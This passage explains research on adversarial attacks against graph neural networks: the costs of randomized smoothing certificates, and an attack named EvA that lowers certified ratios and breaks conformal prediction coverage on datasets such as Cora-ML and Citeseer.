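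Adding random links also brings back the quadratic growth. If each missing link is added with probability 0.01, each copy of arXiv gains about 143 million links, more than 120 times as many as the original graph has. A lower probability keeps the copies sparse, but then the model must give the same prediction on more of them to guarantee robustness against the same number of new links.

Smoothing can also make a model much less accurate. It lowered an ordinary GCN's accuracy on Citeseer from 72.0% to 38.3%, and only 1.7% of predictions were both correct and certified against three new links. The share was 70.7% for GPRGNN trained against PR-BCD, though part of that improvement may come from the model relying less on the graph's links.

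### Attacking the guarantees

A platform computes certificates for the graph it has, which may already contain an attacker's links. Akhondzadeh and colleagues used EvA to lower the certified ratio, the share of predictions with a certificate. EvA can use this ratio directly as its score, as it does with accuracy.

The attack reuses random copies of the original graph and redraws only the links that a candidate changes, because drawing a new set of copies for every candidate would multiply the search's already heavy computation. The attack still has to run the model on all the updated copies.

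On Cora-ML, an attack with a 5% budget reduced the share of predictions that were both correct and certified to less than the accuracy of a network that ignores links. The smoothed model's ordinary accuracy stayed the same, so checking accuracy on labelled accounts would not have revealed the attack. The attack leaves the platform with fewer predictions that it can guarantee. It doesn't disprove the certificates, because they covered up to three deleted links and the attack makes far more changes than that.

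Akhondzadeh and colleagues also attacked conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible classes that should contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. To set it up, a platform could take 100 accounts with known labels and find a score that the correct class reaches for about 90 of them. For a new account, it would list every class that reaches this score. The 90% guarantee holds only if the new accounts resemble the 100 labelled ones.

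EvA changes links so that the two groups no longer match. The attacker doesn't need to know which accounts the platform used to set the threshold, because the attack uses all the unlabelled nodes in their place. On Cora-ML, the share of sets that contained the right class dropped quickly as the budget grew, and more slowly for an adversarially trained model. In a separate attack, EvA made the sets larger, which makes them less useful even when they contain the right class.
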